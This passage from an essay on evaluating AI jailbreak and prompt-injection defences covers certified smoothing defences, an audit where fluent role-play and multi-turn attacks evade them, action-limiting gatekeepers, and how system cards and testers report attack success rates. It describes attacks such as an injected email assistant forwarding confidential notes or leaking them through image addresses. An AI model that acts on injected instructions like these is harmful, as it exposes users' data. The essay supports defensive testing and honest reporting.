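Suppose the user's text has 100 tokens and each copy shows 20. One changed token affects a fifth of the copies, so a majority above 70% is enough. Three changed tokens require a majority above 99%, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify four. Showing only five tokens per copy would extend the certificate to at most 12 changes, but the model would have to recognise a harmful request from five tokens. A role-play attack that rewrites the whole prompt changes far more tokens than either limit allows.

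### A wrong theorem and an unmet premise

The theorem that Cheng and colleagues print is false because its condition is weaker than the one above, requiring only a lead greater than 1 − 2h. In a ten-token text with five tokens visible in each copy, one changed token is visible in half the copies, so h is 0.5 and their condition certifies any majority. Yet an attacker who controls half the votes can overturn a majority of 60 to 40. The error doesn't affect their measured results, in which the success rate of one kind of search-based attack on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

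A role-play attack that gets past SmoothLLM doesn't contradict Robey and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns only k-unstable strings.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences to see how often this happens. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. All the attacks were fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and none were adapted to the defences. For the sequential monitor, the researchers instead spread each harmful goal over four turns of conversation. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes and what pattern would appear if the assumption failed.

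| Defence | Premise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Small edits break the attack | Average ASR of 15.2%, against 13.3% with no defence |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes a plain harmful request | 13.2%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hiding words and filling them in again removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack | 16.0% |
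| Perplexity filter | Attacks are statistically unusual text | No detections in 3,000 checks, 346 of which involved successful jailbreaks |
| Sequential monitor | Harmful turns push up a running score | No alarm in 88% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks |

SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and the monitor's stopping rule have formal guarantees, while the evidence for the other three is experimental. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the premises failed in all six cases. They write that the monitor's guarantee was "inapplicable rather than violated". Its stopping rule is the best possible at catching a rising score quickly, but the score hardly rose in these conversations. The monitor raised alarms in 15% of the conversations that ended harmlessly and 12% of those that ended in a jailbreak.

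The audit is good evidence that these guarantees don't extend to ordinary-language attacks, though some of the details are less certain. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 single-turn prompts, so only the other two could show a defence helping. SmoothLLM appeared to make one of those two, Phi-4, more vulnerable, raising its ASR from 24% to 38%. But this was one of 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model, and chance alone would produce about one difference that large. The judge may also have contributed, because Robey and colleagues found that some judges score a model's complaint about garbled text as a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM garbles text on purpose. The monitor had succeeded 93% of the time in its designers' tests on other attacks, but they had not specified how to add up suspicion from turn to turn, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule.

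A wrong theorem and an unmet premise need different remedies. A mathematician can find a wrong theorem by reading the proof, and correcting it protects everyone who relies on it. Checking the proof can't reveal an unmet premise, because the premise is a claim about attacks. A tester can check the premise against known attacks, as Pratap and colleagues did, but that leaves open whether it will hold for next year's attacks, which is the question the guarantee was supposed to answer.

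### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Developers can avoid that question by assuming that the attacker controls every word the model produces. Take the email assistant that an attacker tricks into forwarding confidential notes. Suppose ordinary software stands between the assistant and the mail server and allows messages only to addresses the user has approved. The developer can then prove that the software blocks messages to every other address, whatever the assistant writes. The proof concerns a short program with fixed rules, so it holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of.

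Pérez-Acle's results show why this can work and what its drawback is. Watching a program will reveal every forbidden action, so software placed in front of the action can stop it when the model attempts it. Approving programs in advance is harder, because no checkable set of rules can admit every safe program and reject every unsafe one. A gatekeeper can still use a checkable list that includes everything it is obliged to allow and nothing it must refuse, but it will turn away some safe programs that it isn't obliged to allow.

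The rules make the email assistant less useful. It can't answer a new customer whose address appears only in an incoming message until the user approves that address. If the user has to approve too many addresses, they may start approving them without reading. A developer can loosen the rules, but every exception increases what a deceived model can do.

The proof also covers only the actions and routes the developer included in it. If the assistant can load images from the web, it might leak the notes through an image address even though the mail rule works. An injection could still make it send the notes to the wrong approved colleague or give the user a false summary. Limiting actions also offers little protection against a jailbreak, where the harm is in the reply itself. To stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, software has to judge the meaning of the text, so the developer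 must again rely on a filter that attackers can try to fool.

### What a limited shift would buy

For harmful replies, then, testers still need an assumption about the attacks. Assuming that future attacks will follow the tested distribution exactly is rarely realistic. A weaker assumption is that their distribution differs from the tested one by no more than a known amount.

One measure of such a difference is the total variation distance, d, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Srivastava uses it to compare the outputs of safe and unsafe models, but it can also compare tested attacks with future ones. Applied to the set of attacks that succeed, the definition gives

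future success rate ≤ tested success rate + d.

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a d of 5% raises the 95% upper limit from about 0.3% to 5.3%. In effect, the added 5 percentage points allow for one attack in 20 being of a kind the test never included, and for all of those attacks succeeding. Running more random attacks barely lowers the limit, because it reduces only the 0.3%.

A tester could instead assume that no attack will become more than, say, ten times as common as it was in the test. The future success rate is then at most ten times the tested one. This limit does improve with more testing, but the assumption rules out any attack that the test could not have drawn.

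| Random draws, all failing | Limit with no shift | Limit with d = 5% | Limit if no attack becomes more than 10 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.03% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 5.003% | 0.03% |

The test results don't establish d or the factor of ten. A developer might be able to justify a small d for all attackers combined, if most of them copy public attacks and the developer keeps sampling what they send. But a single determined attacker who sends only one attack, which made up 0.1% of the tested distribution, shifts the distribution by 99.9%. The inequality then gives a limit above 100%, which is uninformative.

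## What do published reports claim, and what wording does the evidence support?

An upper limit on an attack success rate is useful only to readers who know how the testers chose the attacks and how often they tried each one. Companies differ widely in how much of this they publish, and some of their conclusions cover far more attacks than the testers ran.

### System cards

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released three weeks earlier, uses almost the same words. Anthropic is careful to report the result of a search without claiming that no such jailbreak exists. The statement also doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and how much it shows depends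 on who searched, for how long and by what methods.

Anthropic also warns in the Opus 5.5 card, as quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". In *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of ten defences against prompt injection, for example, the classifier PI-Guard blocked every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

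Claims tend to become broader as they get shorter. According to the card, Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation that Anthropic reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The summary in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), omits this exception and describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection".

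Opus 5's system card reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" across evaluations and red-teaming. The Decoder ran a still broader headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The Decoder's article also reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security company Gray Swan.

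Readers can't safely rank companies by such figures, because the tests differ. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed about prompt injection in mid-2026. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and 129 browser environments of its own. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

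Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* gives a budget of 150 attempts for its general attacker, and Google rewards its automated red team for finding new manipulation techniques. But Damianakis and Psounis note that Google published neither its list of strategies nor any coverage figures. In *Responsibility & Safety*, a page for the general public, Google says automated red-teaming "helped significantly increase" Gemini's protection rate, but it doesn't give the rate before or after, so readers can't check the claim.

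A result also depends on which product the testers attacked. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives standing safety instructions, than through the developer interface without them. So a pass on claude.ai would be weak evidence about another company's product built on the same model.

### Independent testers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 model releases. The company collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them. For chemical and biological misuse, the tracker reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. That chance is 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological requests with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

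The tracker's overview shows these percentages without confidence intervals, whose width depends heavily on the number of attempts. If Astra's 1.4% came from 7 breaks in 500 independent attempts, the two-sided 95% interval would run from about 0.6% to 2.9%, which includes the 2.3% that Gray Swan reports for a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol. If it came from 70 breaks in 5,000, the interval would be 1.1% to 1.8%, and Astra would probably be the more robust of the two.

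Gray Swan reports that in its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the competing models over 12 days and broke them 157,308 times, or with 2.8% of messages. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Because these rates are per message, a person who needs 50 messages to break a model once has a rate of 2%. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, so 74% failed even with weak models to choose from. Some of them may have sent only a few messages, but a report that a red-teamer failed should still give that person's track record.

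*Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, presents a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with a new one that applies "common adversarial techniques". The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This prevents a model that refuses everything from coming first, but it also means that readers can't calculate an attack success rate from the score. If the weights were two-thirds and one-third, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3%. A model that refused 94% and answered 80% would get the same score but comply with six times as many harmful requests.

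Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This is a reasonable way to represent a determined attacker, who can remove the filters from an open model, but it means that the scores for closed models apply to the whole service, while those for open models apply only to the model itself. The company calls the index a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

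*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, gives a fuller account of its sample. It describes 1,849 single-message prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics. A language model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst of six models produced violations on 44% of prompts and the best two on under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. On average, there are fewer than 12 prompts for each pairing of capability and tactic. If a model resisted all 12 prompts in one pairing, the upper limit on its violation rate for that pairing would still be about 22%, even if the prompts were independent random draws.

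Single-turn tests can also miss large differences between models. Cisco, which sells security products, measured similar success rates for single-turn attacks on two models, 2.19% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. With multi-turn attacks, the rate rose to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and to more than twice that, 24.68%, for GPT-5.4. Cisco suggests that developers report both kinds of test together.

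Testing can also produce many harmful replies even when the success rate is low. Franco (2026) used automated adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, in which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak. The strongest attack succeeded on at most 6.1% of the harmful goals, yet the study collected 702 harmful replies in total, across every category of harm. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which counted only universal jailbreaks. Franco concludes that the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. The evidence supports this wording if it means that an attacker can reliably find some request that works, but not if it means that an attacker can reliably get an answer to a particular request, since even the strongest attack failed on more than nine in ten goals.

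### How much can testers keep secret?

Testers have good reasons to withhold attacks, since criminals can copy published jailbreaks and developers can train models on published tests. But if testers withhold everything, readers can't check the conclusion.

Some testers withhold the names of the models they tested. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues complained in *HELM Safety* (2024) that the British government's institute had published results for five models without identifying them. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office released a report on covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), all four gave detailed help with an attack in under 12 hours, but the summary calls them Platforms A to D. Because all four failed, readers still learn that each had a weakness.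 If only two had failed, the letters would have hidden which two.

Most of the information a reader needs is safe to publish. Attackers learn almost nothing from the number of draws, how testers selected them, the number of attempts or the judge's error rate. Oathout and colleagues published most of these facts about their test without printing the prompts.

It is harder to decide whether to publish results for each attack family. Damianakis and Psounis want every evaluation to include them, so that a claim of robustness lists the techniques it is based on. But a table showing 0% attack success for five families and 12% for the sixth would also show attackers which family to try first. A developer could fix the weakness before publishing the breakdown, or give the full table to an outside assessor and publish only the assessor's conclusion. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse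 of AI* appears alongside related work on "embedded assessments", which aim to let assessors examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems.

Outside assessors need enough time as well as access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed one developer's external testing and listed nine outside testers, whose longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks. That may be too short for the strongest models, because Adam Gleave of FAR.AI expects an expert to need weeks to find a universal jailbreak for them.

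### Four claims and the evidence for each

Most conclusions from a passed test fall into one of four types:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These variants failed | A record of every attempt and a check for successes the judge missed | Every other variant, and the same variants sent again |
| At most x% of this pool succeeds | Independent random draws from a defined pool, and a limit that allows for the judge's errors | The strongest variant, and attackers who choose or adapt |
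| Adaptive attackers within a stated budget can't break the model with this family | Several separate campaigns by attackers who have broken similar models, each using the full budget | Larger budgets, better attackers and other families |
| Unseen attacks will fail | An assumption about future attacks that the developer can defend, or a proof that the system blocks the harmful action | Any attack outside the assumption, or any harm outside the proof |

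The third claim doesn't imply the second, because a model could resist ten skilled attackers and still fail on 1% of a pool of attacks that none of them tried. A developer who wants to make both claims has to run both tests.

Damianakis and Psounis limit their result for static attacks to the first claim. They replayed successful AutoPI injections, unchanged, against three system-level defences, and between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. Because AutoPI could not adapt its injections to the defences, they call these rates lower bounds on what it could achieve.

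For the third claim, the unit of the budget matters. Climbing the Hill, one of AutoPI's rivals, broke 42.6% of scenarios on the first attempt and 87.4% within 100. But one AutoPI attempt takes about 0.6 seconds of processor time and one PIMiner attempt about 14, so a hundred AutoPI attempts use less processor time than five PIMiner attempts. Davies measures people's effort in hours, and reports that jailbreaking one model for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours. A budget in hours is easier to relate to a real attacker, provided the report also describes the attacker's skill.

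### What a report should state

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides red-teaming into eight phases, from planning to remediation, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. One transcript may be enough to reproduce a successful attack. To reproduce a pass, another team needs the sample and the settings. A report on a passed test should therefore state:

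- the exact system, including the model version, standing instructions, filters, means of access and date;
- the source of the attacks, and whether the developer could have trained on them;
- how the testers chose the attacks and the harmful requests, with the number from each attack family;
- the number of attempts per request, whether the attacks were adaptive, the budget and the stopping rule;
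- the definition of success, including any threshold such as "universal" or "critical", and the share of successes the judge misses on similar replies;
- the number of successes and draws, with an interval and the population it describes;
- how the same attacks performed on a weaker or undefended model;
- how often the system completes harmless tasks;
- which planned attacks never ran, and which known families the test left out.

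Testers should settle some of these points in advance. Oathout and colleagues write their taxonomy and scoring rules before testing begins, which prevents a team from redefining success after seeing the replies. For tests of AI agents, the weaker-model comparison can include a check on ability. Damianakis and Psounis gave Qwen the attacker's tasks directly, as if the user had asked for them, to see which ones it could complete. If an agent can't carry out a task even when its user asks, its failure to do so after an injection doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

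Take an invented example of an overbroad sentence: "Our assistant is secure against jailbreaks and blocked 100% of attacks in extensive red-teaming." Suppose the company had run a good test. It could write this instead:

> In November 2026, we made 1,000 independent random draws from our library of attacks, paired each with a random request from a set of 300 and sent each pair once to the public version of the assistant. Our staff read all 1,000 replies and found no harmful answers. At 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of such pairs would succeed on one attempt. Two specialists also spent 40 hours each on adaptive role-play attacks without success, although both had broken our previous model within six hours. We did not test attacks that use images, and these results do not show how the assistant would respond to techniques outside our library.

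For a launch announcement with room for only one line, the company could write: "None of 1,000 random attacks from our library succeeded."
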